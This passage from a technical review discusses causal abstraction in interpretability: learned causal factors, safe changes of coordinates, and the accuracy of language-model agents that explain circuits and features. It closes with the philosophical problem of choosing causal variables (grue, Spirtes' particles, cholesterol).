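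| Property of the number | Linear correlation | Measure that allows curves |
|---|---|---|
| divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| divisible by 5 (irrelevant to the task) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

One factor clearly tracks whether the number is even. The score for divisibility by 6 is less impressive than it looks, because a factor that recorded only evenness would already have a correlation of 0.45 with that property. The evidence is weak for divisibility by 3, the harder half of the task, and the digit sum did hardly better than divisibility by 5, which is irrelevant to the task. The networks answer almost perfectly, so they must separate even multiples of 3 from other even numbers, but the three factors seem to leave out much of that calculation.

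The factors may also describe the networks' computation in terms that nobody thought to check. Saulus and colleagues suggest that the networks might use a shortcut that works only up to one million, perhaps one involving divisibility by 5. The evaluation cannot distinguish a wrong factor from an unfamiliar one, because nobody knows the right factors. Although it produced numbers, the evaluation was qualitative in that the researchers compared factors with properties they expected and interpreted the agreement. They left steering experiments, which would change the factors and check whether the networks' answers changed accordingly, to future work. Interchange interventions on the even-number factor would have been a natural first test.

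### What other methods require

Earlier methods also learn parts of an abstraction but require more information to start with. Saulus and colleagues mention four, by Zennaro, Felekis, Massidda, D'Acunto and their respective colleagues, that learn the map between a low-level and a high-level model. All four need data or statistical information from both levels. That requirement is reasonable for an economist who has figures for households and for the whole country, but a neural network comes with no recordings of its high-level variables.

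*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) uses only low-level data, but the researcher has to choose a target. In one example, weights are joined by springs, and the target is the final horizontal speed of their centre of mass. The simulation tracks every weight, but only the sum of all horizontal forces over time affects the target, so one high-level cause can replace thousands of low-level ones. The interventions are shifts, which add an amount to a variable without disconnecting it from its usual causes, just as a push changes a weight's motion without cancelling the pull of the springs.

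The researcher also fixes the high-level graph, in which the causes Z₁ to Zₙ point to the target Y and not to one another. In the version that Kekić and colleagues analyse mathematically, the maps are linear and the target is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. This version could not express the equality algorithm, because no weighted sum of L and R gives its output.

A 2024 method by Zhu and colleagues needs no target. But according to Saulus and colleagues, it assumes linear models and shift interventions, and each low-level variable can belong to only one factor.

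| Approach | What the researcher has to supply or assume | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Chalupka and colleagues | a target behaviour, and experiments on it | one cause, as groups of images |
| the four map-learning methods | data or distributions from both levels | a map between the levels |
| Kekić and colleagues | a target, a fixed graph and shift interventions | causes of the target and their effects on it |
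| Zhu and colleagues | linear models, shift interventions and disjoint groups of variables | high-level variables and a model over them |
| Saulus and colleagues | a low-rank graph, the number of factors and anchors | factors and the graph between them |

The approach in the last row needs no target and no high-level data, but its assumptions are about the network's internals, which makes them harder to check. They may also be modelling choices in another form.

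### Which changes of coordinates are harmless

With any of these methods, two training runs may return the same factor on different scales or spread it differently over several coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, by Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, determines which of these differences matter. The paper starts from a representation whose coordinates are divided into blocks, with one concept per block and a constructive abstraction already defined. It then identifies which invertible changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve every abstraction built on those blocks.

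The permissible changes of coordinates re-express each block separately, in any invertible way, and may then rearrange the coordinates, as long as the researcher keeps track of where each block went. For example, in the hand-built network we can replace h₁ and h₂ with their sum and their difference. L is still 1 when both new coordinates are zero, and setting both still sets L and nothing else. The effect of setting a single coordinate can change, so experimenters should intervene on whole blocks.

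Mixing two blocks can destroy this correspondence. Suppose one coordinate stores L and another stores R, and we replace them with

y₁ = 1 if L and R differ, otherwise 0

y₂ = R

The new coordinates preserve all the information, but reading L now takes both of them. Setting L to 0 used to mean writing a 0 in one place. Now it means copying y₂ into y₁, so the value written equals R. This has the same effect on L, but it no longer sets a block to a fixed value.

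Some changes that mix the blocks still preserve a given abstraction. Suppose there are four binary coordinates, and the first concept records whether x₁ and x₂ differ and the second whether x₃ and x₄ differ. Flipping both x₁ and x₂ whenever x₃ is 1 mixes the blocks but preserves this abstraction, because the two flips cancel in the first concept. The theorem guarantees only that every change outside the safe class breaks at least one abstraction.

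This is useful for methods that learn variables, because any differences they leave undetermined should fall inside the safe class. The anchor theorem meets this condition because it determines the factors up to their order and an invertible function of each factor's values, so each factor is a block with a single coordinate. Recovering the factors only up to a rotation would not be good enough, since a rotation can mix L with R.

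In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained eleven autoencoders on the same artificial data, each with two blocks of two coordinates. They used one as a reference and kept the four others that could reconstruct the data accurately. An edit that set a concept to a chosen value in the reference also worked after translation to the other four, with an error of at most 1.2% of the variance in the data, compared with about 0.8% for reconstruction alone. But the researchers used the known concept values to work out which block held which concept and how to read it, so the experiment shows that an interpretation can carry over from one representation to another once it has been supplied.

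### A variable without a name

In these results, a variable's "meaning" is its causal role, which consists of what determines it and what it influences. A method can learn this role without a description in human terms. In the five-neuron example, anyone with the learned formulas can predict that raising Z₁ by 1 will raise X₅ by 3, whether Z₁ stands for a temperature, a grammatical number or something with no name. Such predictions may be enough for controlling a system.

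To explain the system to a person, someone has to find out what the values have in common. The researchers who studied divisibility by 6 did this by comparing factors with a short list of properties, so they could recognise only what was on the list. Chalupka and colleagues offer an alternative with their image editor. It makes the smallest change it can find that moves an image into a different causal class. A person who sees a horizontal bar appear each time can name the cause without having listed it beforehand. The cause is easy to name here because the bar is visible. For a factor inside a protein-folding network, the smallest effective change might slightly adjust dozens of activations, and someone would still have to work out what that change represents.

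## Hypotheses proposed by language models

Language models can help name an unfamiliar factor or component. For several years, researchers have shown them texts on which a neuron or feature is active and asked for a short description. More recent systems use agents, language models that can call tools and run code over many steps. An agent can test its description on the network and revise it, much as a researcher tests and revises a hypothesis using interchange interventions.

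### One circuit, step by step

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HYVE, an agent that explains what each component does in a circuit that people or an automatic search has already located.

One of their circuits belongs to a two-layer transformer that reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For c, x, a the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks every x, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. (An attention head moves information between positions by taking a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1.) HYVE receives the names of the two components and five examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, it dealt with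 the MLP like this:

1. Observation. HYVE wrote code to record the MLP's output for different letters. The output for x was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other letters, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart from one another.
2. Hypothesis. It proposed that the MLP detects x and writes a yes-or-no signal at each position.
3. Validation. It replaced the MLP's output for an x with its output for a c, and then did the reverse. The network's answer changed almost as much as if the letter itself had changed (normalised effects of 0.97 and 0.99).
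4. Classification. Only at this stage does the language model see a list of five standard roles. It chose "indicator", a component that detects a property of a single input.
5. Summary. After explaining both components, it described the task correctly as a running proportion of x's.

If a test refutes a hypothesis, HYVE returns to the second step and adds the refuted claim to the prompt. An ambiguous result also counts as a refutation. The language model can propose up to three hypotheses per component and has five attempts to run its code at each stage.

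HYVE was less accurate about the attention head. Its hypothesis was right that the head computes the running fraction, but wrong that the head attends mostly to positions with an x. The head computes the fraction by attending equally to all positions so far. If it attended only to x's, the average would be 1 from the first x onwards. One plan for testing the head was to replace its output with an average value and see whether the network's answers got worse. This test could not have revealed the mistake, because the answers would get worse whether the head attended equally to all positions or mostly to x's.

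### Results on 84 circuits

Khan and colleagues know the correct roles because each network in their benchmark follows a known program. The networks come from an earlier project, InterpBench, which used a stricter form of interchange intervention training to make chosen components play the roles of the programs' variables. The programs count, sort, match or compute fractions. The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components in total. People labelled each component by tracing it back to its line in the program.

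The table gives the scores for four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged all the descriptions. Each gave every role description 0, 0.5 or 1 and marked every task description right or wrong. When the two disagreed, the lower judgement counts.

| Language model | Correct role tags | Quality of role descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
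|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role tags are easier to guess than they look. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are "mappers", which transform each input separately, and 32 of the 43 attention heads are "aggregators". Someone who tagged every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator, without running anything, would be right 64% of the time. The description scores are more informative, and even the best model averages only a little better than half right.

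Accuracy on the task descriptions partly measures how well a language model can guess a rule from five examples. HYVE is instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HYVE's fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code matched HYVE's accuracy on task descriptions, but it performed a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

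To find out where HYVE goes wrong, Khan and colleagues rated its intermediate steps on 17 components. With each of the three proprietary models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from HYVE's observations, compared with seven for Qwen. Validation was much less reliable, and they conclude that it is the main obstacle. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but about half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often checked only part of the hypothesis.

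This conclusion about the process is fair, but a hypothesis can follow from an observation and still be false. Skipping validation altogether also had a limited effect on the scores, lowering the share of correct task descriptions by 14 percentage points with Gemini, 10 with Claude, 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. HYVE therefore gets most of its correct answers by looking at the activations and guessing well, and its tests are more useful for justifying an explanation than for finding one.

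### Adding three numbers in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, a model with ordinary training. Given a prompt such as "12+30+41=", a few of the model's attention heads carry the three numbers to the last position. The researchers chose ten components and ran their own interventions on 99 prompts to work out what each one does. They deliberately included four whose outputs resemble the correct answer but whose removal makes almost no difference.

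HYVE, again using Claude, revised its hypothesis about one head after a test refuted it. The head attends mostly to the third number, so HYVE first proposed that it is the main carrier of that number, but removing the head did not lower accuracy. HYVE then proposed that the head is a backup that matters only when two other heads are missing. When it removed all three, accuracy fell much further than when it removed only the other two. In the researchers' own measurements, removing the two heads lowers accuracy to 41%, and removing the backup as well lowers it to 12%.

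Three people rated the final descriptions. Claude had eight right and two partly right, GPT-5.4 had six right and three partly right, and Gemini had one right and two partly right. Gemini had written the best descriptions on the small networks, but here it often assumed that a component whose output resembles the answer helps produce it. One circuit is too little evidence to rank language models, but Gemini's drop from best to worst suggests that results on small, tidy networks may not hold for large ones.

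### Comparing agents with published explanations

Researchers could test agents on many more natural circuits by using published explanations as the answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong when they tried this on six published circuits, ranging from eight attention heads in GPT-2 small to 64 in LLaMA-7B. Their agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.1, examines one component at a time. It can look at attention patterns, swap a component's output between prompts, and see which words that output makes more likely. It made an average of 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds. Claude then grouped the components by role.

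For comparison, a one-shot system gave the same language model a fixed set of experimental results and prompted it once for an explanation. Another language model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions. The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the published accounts, about as well as the one-shot system's did.

The score may be too coarse to show what the agent's extra work achieved. For each circuit, the judge chooses among only two to seven published descriptions. In the indirect object task, where the answer is one of two people, the agent tested whether a head also worked on sentences about companies sending proposals. Such a test can make an explanation more precise, but this does not raise the score if the vaguer explanation already matches the right description.

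Agreement can also come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect object circuit in GPT-2, it listed the groups of heads, their roles, and their layer and head numbers without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. This would have been easy to miss because Claude did not mention recognising the circuit during its analysis and mostly used different terms from the original paper. Its explanations were also imperfect, even though it effectively had the answers.

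Claude did not recall the circuit for tracking which object is in which box, but the task makes the algorithm easy to guess. Claude proposed linking each object to its box, finding the box in question, and copying the object, which is much like the published algorithm.

To separate memory from evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results with a scrambled copy:

shown result = (1 − α) · true result + α · scrambled result

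Suppose a head's output favours "Mary" with a probability of 0.9, and scrambling moves that 0.9 to "table". With α = 0.5, Claude sees about 0.45 for each. With α = 0.8, it sees 0.18 for "Mary" and 0.72 for "table". On the indirect object task, the scores of both systems changed little up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially above it. Claude must have used the evidence, because scrambling would not have lowered its scores if it had only been reciting from memory. The stable scores at lower values are harder to interpret. Claude may have picked out the true pattern from the noise, and knowing what such circuits usually look like would help.

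In some disagreements, the published account looked doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, though it might do so more regularly in the sentences from the original task. The published account of the box-tracking circuit assigns 40 heads to a group that fetches the correct object, but on 500 examples, only 12 of them attended most to the correct object more than half the time. An agent could therefore lose points for describing the other 28 accurately.

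### Checking groups by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a way to check a grouping of attention heads without a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's predictions. The check exchanges the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately those that determine what the heads write. The distance between the two heads is the average change in the predictions. In a good grouping, heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest.

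The silhouette score measures this. A head's score is (b − a) ÷ max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.6. Averaged over heads, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on five circuits, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' published groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings scored better than chance but usually worse than the experts'.

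The check cannot replace an answer key, because it uses only the groups, not their descriptions. Replacing every description with a wrong one would not change the score. Heads in different layers may also do the same job in different coordinates. Swapping their weights would then disrupt the network and make them look unrelated.

### Agents that find and describe features

Feature dictionaries present a different problem, because a user may not know which of thousands of features to examine. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) divides the work between two agents. Given a request such as "find features for Spanish", the first agent compares activations on labelled groups of prompts to find features that are more active in one group. A language model then screens these candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

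The second agent tries to improve the description of a feature. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them, and revises the description to account for the failures. In one case, the initial description was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and the revised one added that the text is in informal French. When two descriptions fit about equally well, the system reports both.

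Marin-Llobet and Ferrando rank each feature's original description and four revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Because four of the five candidates are revisions, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that rate, and GPT-4o mini's original descriptions came first more often than chance would predict. The win rates therefore do not show that revision usually helps, although the French example shows that it can.

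Other evidence is mixed. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* argues that some features seem impossible to interpret only because earlier studies allowed only one attempt at explaining them, and uses agents to refine explanations through targeted experiments. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that an agent able to test hypotheses and steer the model performed only as well as a standard one-shot system. Human experts scored lower than both, so either people are worse at this task than software or the score measures something other than how good an explanation is.

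Most of the seven measures also concern when a feature is active, not what it does. The agents can test a feature's effect on the output, but the ranking normally excludes these tests.

### Newer models

Some of these skills have improved more than others as language models have become stronger. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on finding features for 20 concepts in a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, an agent writes test texts, sees which features are active on them, and submits one feature. Kimi K3 had the best overall score, 65.8, compared with 85.6 for features that experts had chosen.

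The agents often designed good tests. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats. It then tried "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", which gave 44 and 25, and correctly rejected the feature because it detected the letters "cat". But when the same model was looking for a feature for Portuguese, it submitted one that was more active on the English text it used as a control (4.5) than on the Portuguese text (3.8).

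The agents came close to the experts at finding features that separate a concept from similar texts (92.9 for the best agent against 98.9). They did much worse at finding features that push the model's output towards the concept (31.5 against 57.8). Part of this gap may come from the set-up, since the agents could measure activations but not test a feature's effect before submitting it.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) leave more of the investigation to the agents. Their system, *Mechanist*, can start from just a topic. It proposes a phenomenon and a mechanism, runs experiments and revises its claims, using a library of 32 methods and a database of 13,000 studies. One of its investigations, with Claude Opus 4.7, was about beliefs. A language model that has the correct location of the World Cup final is told that James thinks the final is somewhere else. The model must then answer questions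 about the real location and about James's belief.

In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head lowered accuracy on questions about what James thinks from 86% to 34%, with little effect on questions about reality. Switching off three other heads lowered accuracy on questions about reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on questions about what James thinks to 100%. Switching off random heads had little effect. Wang and colleagues call these "belief heads" and compare the errors to people's difficulty separating their own knowledge from other people's beliefs.

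The interventions give good evidence that the heads matter, but weaker evidence that the name describes what they do. The answer about James is always in the prompt, while the answer about reality has to come from memory. A head that copies from the prompt and three that recall facts would produce the same pattern without representing anyone's beliefs. Prompts that mention a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone could help distinguish these explanations.

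It is also unclear whether access to a network's internals helps these agents much. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that current mechanistic tools do not clearly help interpretability agents. Predicting behaviour differs from explaining a circuit, but the prediction result is consistent with HYVE's success at guessing tasks from examples.

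### What the agents automate

| System | What people supply | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| HYVE | a circuit, five examples and helper code | a role for each component and a description of the task |
| Agent of Haklay and colleagues | a circuit, 20 prompts and analysis tools | roles, and groups of components with similar roles |
| Agents of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | a feature dictionary, a request and labelled prompts | features with descriptions |
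| Agents tested by Tan and colleagues | a concept, a layer and its feature dictionary | one feature |
| *Mechanist* | a topic and a library of methods | claims about mechanisms, with experiments |

These systems automate a good deal of the researcher's routine work, including the choice of experiments. Their output is usually a description in words, which is still some way from a causal model. For the network that computes fractions, the remaining step is short. The high-level model has one variable Zᵢ per position, equal to 1 if letter i is an x and 0 otherwise, and its output at position t is

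(Z₁ + … + Z_t) ÷ t.

This model predicts the exact effect of an intervention. For the sequence c, x, a, changing Z₁ from 0 to 1 should change the outputs from 0, 1/2, 1/3 to 1, 1, 2/3. The descriptions "detects x" and "computes a running fraction" express nearly the same model, but a person has to turn them into variables and a formula before computing an IIA. A language model that can write the code for an intervention could presumably write this formula too. Turning descriptions into a formula would take much longer for a circuit with 64 heads and loosely worded roles.

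### Hypotheses from human text

Language models are a useful source of hypotheses because they are trained on text from more fields than any one researcher has read about, including linguistics, mathematics and papers on interpretability. Nobody can list every algorithm that solves a task, but a language model can suggest a few sensible ones at once. Wang and colleagues found that *Mechanist* produced a wider range of hypotheses with its database of studies than without it. Human researchers borrow ideas in the same way. For example, Geiger and colleagues took their candidate models of BERT from natural logic.

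The same training may also favour explanations that people have already written. In the indirect object task, the one-shot system described a head with the published term "name mover". The agent concluded that this head responds only to people and added that this "makes evolutionary sense" because of how human social interactions work. A language model asked how Llama adds two-digit numbers would very likely suggest carrying. The alignment search that Sutter and colleagues tested would then have confirmed that hypothesis, but it would also have confirmed one in which the carry is worth 3.

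A good test can correct a bad first guess, as it did for the backup head in Llama. But the same language model proposes the next hypothesis, so rejecting every familiar explanation does not by itself produce an unfamiliar one. A bias towards the literature saves time when the network solves a task in a way that resembles something already published. Otherwise, the agent may keep proposing variations on the wrong idea, or settle for a familiar description that passes a weak test.

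The existing benchmarks can hardly distinguish these cases, because people wrote all the answers. The small networks run human-written programs, the published circuits have human explanations, and Tan and colleagues chose named concepts. A more demanding benchmark could use the same training method to build networks around randomly generated programs, which solve their tasks in ways no person would choose. An agent that explained these networks correctly would have had to learn their mechanisms from the networks themselves.

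## Whether search only moves the modeller's choices

Automating the search for a high-level model may only move the modeller's choices from the model to the set-up of the search. This objection applies to every route to a high-level model, because a search can return only what its hypothesis space contains, and a person defines that space. It also applies to building test networks around randomly generated programs, since someone would have to write the generator. A generator that combines logic gates produces different programs from one that combines arithmetic operations, and an agent might explain one kind well and fail on the other.

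### Where the choices go

A researcher who writes a high-level model by hand chooses its variables, their values, and the graph. Someone who sets up a search chooses the space of candidates, the interventions that count as evidence, the score, and a way to break ties.

| Route | Space of candidates | Interventions that count | What scores well | What breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model written by hand | the researcher's own variables and graph | swaps between chosen inputs at chosen places | agreement with the predicted outputs | the researcher's judgement |
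| DAS | the same model, with any subspace of a given size | swaps in rotated coordinates | the same | which layers and sizes the researcher tries, and where training ends up |
| Exhaustive search for formulas | formulas built from chosen gates, up to a chosen depth | swaps between all inputs | perfect agreement | often nothing, or a preference for short formulas |
| Revision from failed swaps | a first model, plus any split of the inputs that people can interpret | swaps in both directions between inputs | large groups in which 98% of pairs agree | the size of the group, then a person's reading of it |
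| Circuit discovery | components and connections of a chosen kind | replacing values with those from contrast prompts | a small change in a chosen metric | the threshold, and sometimes the order of the tests |
| Sparse autoencoder | a chosen number of directions | none during training | accurate reconstruction from few features | the strength of the sparsity penalty |
| Learned factors | graphs with a chosen number of factors | overwriting recorded neurons, if the data include such runs | accurate prediction of activations | anchors and a limit on links |
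| Language-model agent | whatever the language model proposes | experiments that the agent writes | passing the agent's own tests | the order in which the agent thinks of hypotheses |

The people who develop these methods largely concede that search still depends on the modeller's choices. Li and colleagues list dependence on "a prior task construal" as one of the two main limitations of their method. Saulus and colleagues write that unsupervised objectives usually "admit many equivalent solutions", so they need further constraints or assumptions. Saulus and colleagues use a small number of factors and anchors as theirs.

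The modeller even has to choose a definition of abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* reports that researchers do not agree on when to use each of several closely related definitions. The choice affects what a search can find, since a search restricted to constructive abstraction, for example, cannot return factors that share neurons.

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the objection further. It argues that people define variables before causal inference begins and that the formalism can't supply or validate their definitions, so people can't say anything about hypothesis spaces they didn't choose. It also argues that although changing one transcoder feature in a language model is very precise, that precision doesn't show that the feature stands for the concept in its label.

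### One task in two vocabularies

The equality task shows how much can depend on the choice of variables. Algorithm A computes the output by comparing L and R, which record whether the left and right pairs match. Suppose we keep L but replace R with E, which is 1 if L equals R and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, because R is 1 exactly when L equals E, but the output is now a copy of E.

Does L affect the output? Take the input (a,a,b,c), where only the left pair matches.

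| | L | R | E | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L set to 0, R held fixed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L set to 0, E held fixed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For every input, flipping L changes the output if R stays fixed, but not if E does. The two vocabularies are factually consistent, because "set L to 0" describes a different operation in each.

We can carry out both operations on the hand-built network. The input (1,1,2,3) gives the first-layer activations (0, 0, 0, 1) and the answer "false". Setting h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 1 flips L and leaves R unchanged, and the answer becomes "true". To hold E fixed instead, we also have to set h₄ to 0. The activations are then (0, 1, 0, 0), and the answer is still "false".

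One might break the tie by preferring the operation that changes fewer neurons. This rule favours L and R in this network, but L and E in the network with units u = L + R and v = L − R. In that second network, the same input gives (u, v) = (1, 1). Flipping L with R fixed gives (0, 0), which changes both units, while flipping L with E fixed gives (1, −1), which changes only v. For every input, flipping L changes both units when R is fixed and just one, either u or v, when E is fixed.

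For algorithm A, DAS would learn a 45-degree rotation. After that rotation the count favours L and R again, because each new coordinate depends on only L or only R. The rule therefore gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen which coordinates to count.

In an interchange intervention, the alignment map determines which coordinates the experimenter overwrites and therefore which stay fixed. The two-unit network stored L and E but did not use L. L seemed to affect the output because the new coordinates held R fixed instead of E. The theorem covers the extreme case of this freedom, in which unrestricted maps can fit every algorithm to every suitable network.

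Geiger, Harding and Icard show that the translation requires an extra change. In the model with L and E, setting L to 1 without changing R means fixing L at 1 and also replacing the formula for E with one that depends only on the last two objects.

### Green, grue and cholesterol

Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem since Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald found to be green before that date is also grue. The evidence up to then therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two hypotheses imply different colours for emeralds first examined later.

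Which colour words need a date in their definitions depends on which words we start with. "Grue" seems artificial because we define it from "green" and "blue" by mentioning a date. If we start instead with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, green things are those that are grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. R and E are symmetrical in the same way, since we can define either in terms of L and the other. Goodman's answer was that people have a long record of making predictions with "green" and none with "grue". This helps a search that takes its hypotheses from human language, but helps little with factors that nobody has used before.

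Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives a causal version. Two particles sit on a line at positions P₁ and P₂, and neither affects the other. We can describe the same system with

C = 2P₁ + P₂

D = P₁ + 2P₂

If P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Raising C from 7 to 10 while D stays at 8 moves the first particle to 4 and the second to 2. Changing one variable in either description therefore changes both variables in the other. C and D are correlated across a population of such pairs, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Algorithms that infer causes from correlations normally assume that this cannot happen.

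One could argue that the positions are the right variables because the particles are in separate places, and nothing could reliably change C alone without coordinating both particles. Spirtes grants that this argument may be enough for particles. It does not help with economies or personalities, because variables such as GDP and inflation do not occupy separate regions of space. Neural networks fall between these cases, because an experimenter can overwrite any neuron separately, but the interesting variables often don't correspond to separate neurons.

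Even so, some descriptions work better than others. Spirtes argues that the wrong variables make causal inference harder, because they can add arrows and even cycles to a simple graph. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, takes the example to suggest that there is no single "correct" set of causal variables. He extends the result to linear causal models in general, then asks how far experiments or a preference for simpler systems can narrow the choice.

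Some variables are worse in a more practical way, because the same change to them can have opposite effects. *But Where Do the Variables of My Causal Model Come From* gives a hypothetical example in which some studies find that a diet that raises cholesterol increases heart disease, while others find that it reduces it. Separating LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, from HDL cholesterol, which protects against it, resolves the contradiction. Total cholesterol has the same defect as the category of cheap insurance plans, because raising it by 20 can mean 20 more of either kind.

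According to *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, this ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error. The paper reports that James Woodward and others have responded by ruling out variables when interventions on them give misleading causal information. Data can sometimes reveal such variables. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso show that ill-defined variables can mislead standard search methods, and propose detecting them by separating the data into statistically independent components.

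This constraint rules out total cholesterol but allows both R and E, since the interventions are well defined in both vocabularies. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) makes a more general criticism of Woodward's theory, which explains an outcome by what would change it under intervention. Franklin-Hall argues that the theory places too few constraints on variables to show that a high-level explanation is ever the best one.

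One answer is that the choice of variables depends on a purpose, but once the purpose is clear, which variables serve it is a fact about the network and not a matter of the modeller's taste. For example, someone who wants to correct a network's result for the left pair, and have the answer change accordingly, needs L and R, while someone who only wants to monitor the answer can use E alone.

Research on agency has a similar starting point. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, and uses this definition to build an algorithm that looks for agents in experimental data. Suppose the variables are the direction a mouse takes, where it ends up and whether it gets some cheese. An experimenter can move the cheese, give the mouse time to adapt and see whether it now goes the other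 way. If it does, the algorithm can classify the direction as a decision. The algorithm could not do this if nobody had listed the direction as a variable. But the list alone doesn't determine which variable is a decision, because a toy that always rolled left would give a different result with the same variables.

### Three versions of the objection

"Search only moves the choices" can mean any of three things:

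- Every search has a bias.
- The bias settles the answer.
- A search gains nothing over hypotheses that people write themselves.

Every search has a bias, because any finite set of observations fits many models and a method without preferences could not choose one. The same is true of a person choosing a model by hand. A bias can help if the network shares it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that people and neural networks both learn in ways that favour compact descriptions. The short algorithms that researchers like to propose may therefore resemble the solutions that training tends to find.

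But the length of a description can depend on its vocabulary. With L and E, the formula for the output is shorter than in algorithm A because it only copies E, but the formula for E is longer because it compares all four objects. Anyone who prefers simpler descriptions therefore needs a rule for what to count.

If the modeller's choices determined the result, a search would return the same result whatever the network did. We can check this by changing the network or the layer. On the equality task, linear maps gave different results in different layers, but a RevNet succeeded in every layer and even on an untrained network. At least on this task, then, the modeller's choices determined the result for the RevNet but not for the linear maps.

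It is harder to say how much a search helps. DAS clearly helps choose subspaces, because nobody could pick one by hand from a layer with thousands of dimensions. There is less evidence that searching helps choose variables. The searches have recovered "p and q" in GPT-2 and evenness in the networks that test divisibility by 6, but people already knew about both variables.

Still, choosing a space of models requires much less knowledge than choosing one model. Saying that a network computes L and R is a specific claim, while saying that certain neurons influence one another through three factors restricts the search but leaves almost everything open. With 96 neurons and three factors, there are 288 neuron–factor pairs, and each pair can be linked in one direction, linked in the other or unlinked. That makes 3²⁸⁸ patterns, or about 10¹³⁷, before any further restriction. However, even a space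 this large may not contain a good model.

### When the evidence rejects a candidate

When a hypothesis space contains models that contradict one another, tests on the network can decide between them, as they did for the price-checking algorithms and the formulas for XOR.

We can also use the evidence to decide between R and E once we have fixed the alignment. Suppose we align L with h₁ and h₂ in the hand-built network. The model with L and E predicts that swapping L will never change the output. Across the five pairs of inputs in the first table of this reference, that prediction is right only for the pair whose source and base have the same value of L, while Algorithm A's predictions are right for all five.

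A defender of E could reply that the swap was not a fair test because it changed E as well as L. That reply is legitimate, but it requires a different alignment map, so the experiment has rejected E only for this alignment. The rejection has force only because the permitted maps are limited, and someone has to justify that limit.

Rejecting the other listed candidates does not show that the remaining one is right. All the candidates may leave out the same part of the network, as they did for some of the networks that read coloured digits. Searching a wider space of models makes this omission less likely, but also lets in more models that fit by chance.

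### Varying the assumptions

A researcher can change a search's settings and run it again, but can't easily do the same with the thinking behind a person's hypothesis. For example, someone who has learned to carry when adding can't think about addition again as if they hadn't.

For the divisibility networks, one could repeat the search with two, four and six factors instead of three. If a factor for evenness appeared each time, the choice of three could not explain it. If it appeared only with three factors, we should trust it less. The comparison of sparse autoencoders of different sizes was a test of this kind. It showed that the features depend on the size, but not which size to prefer.

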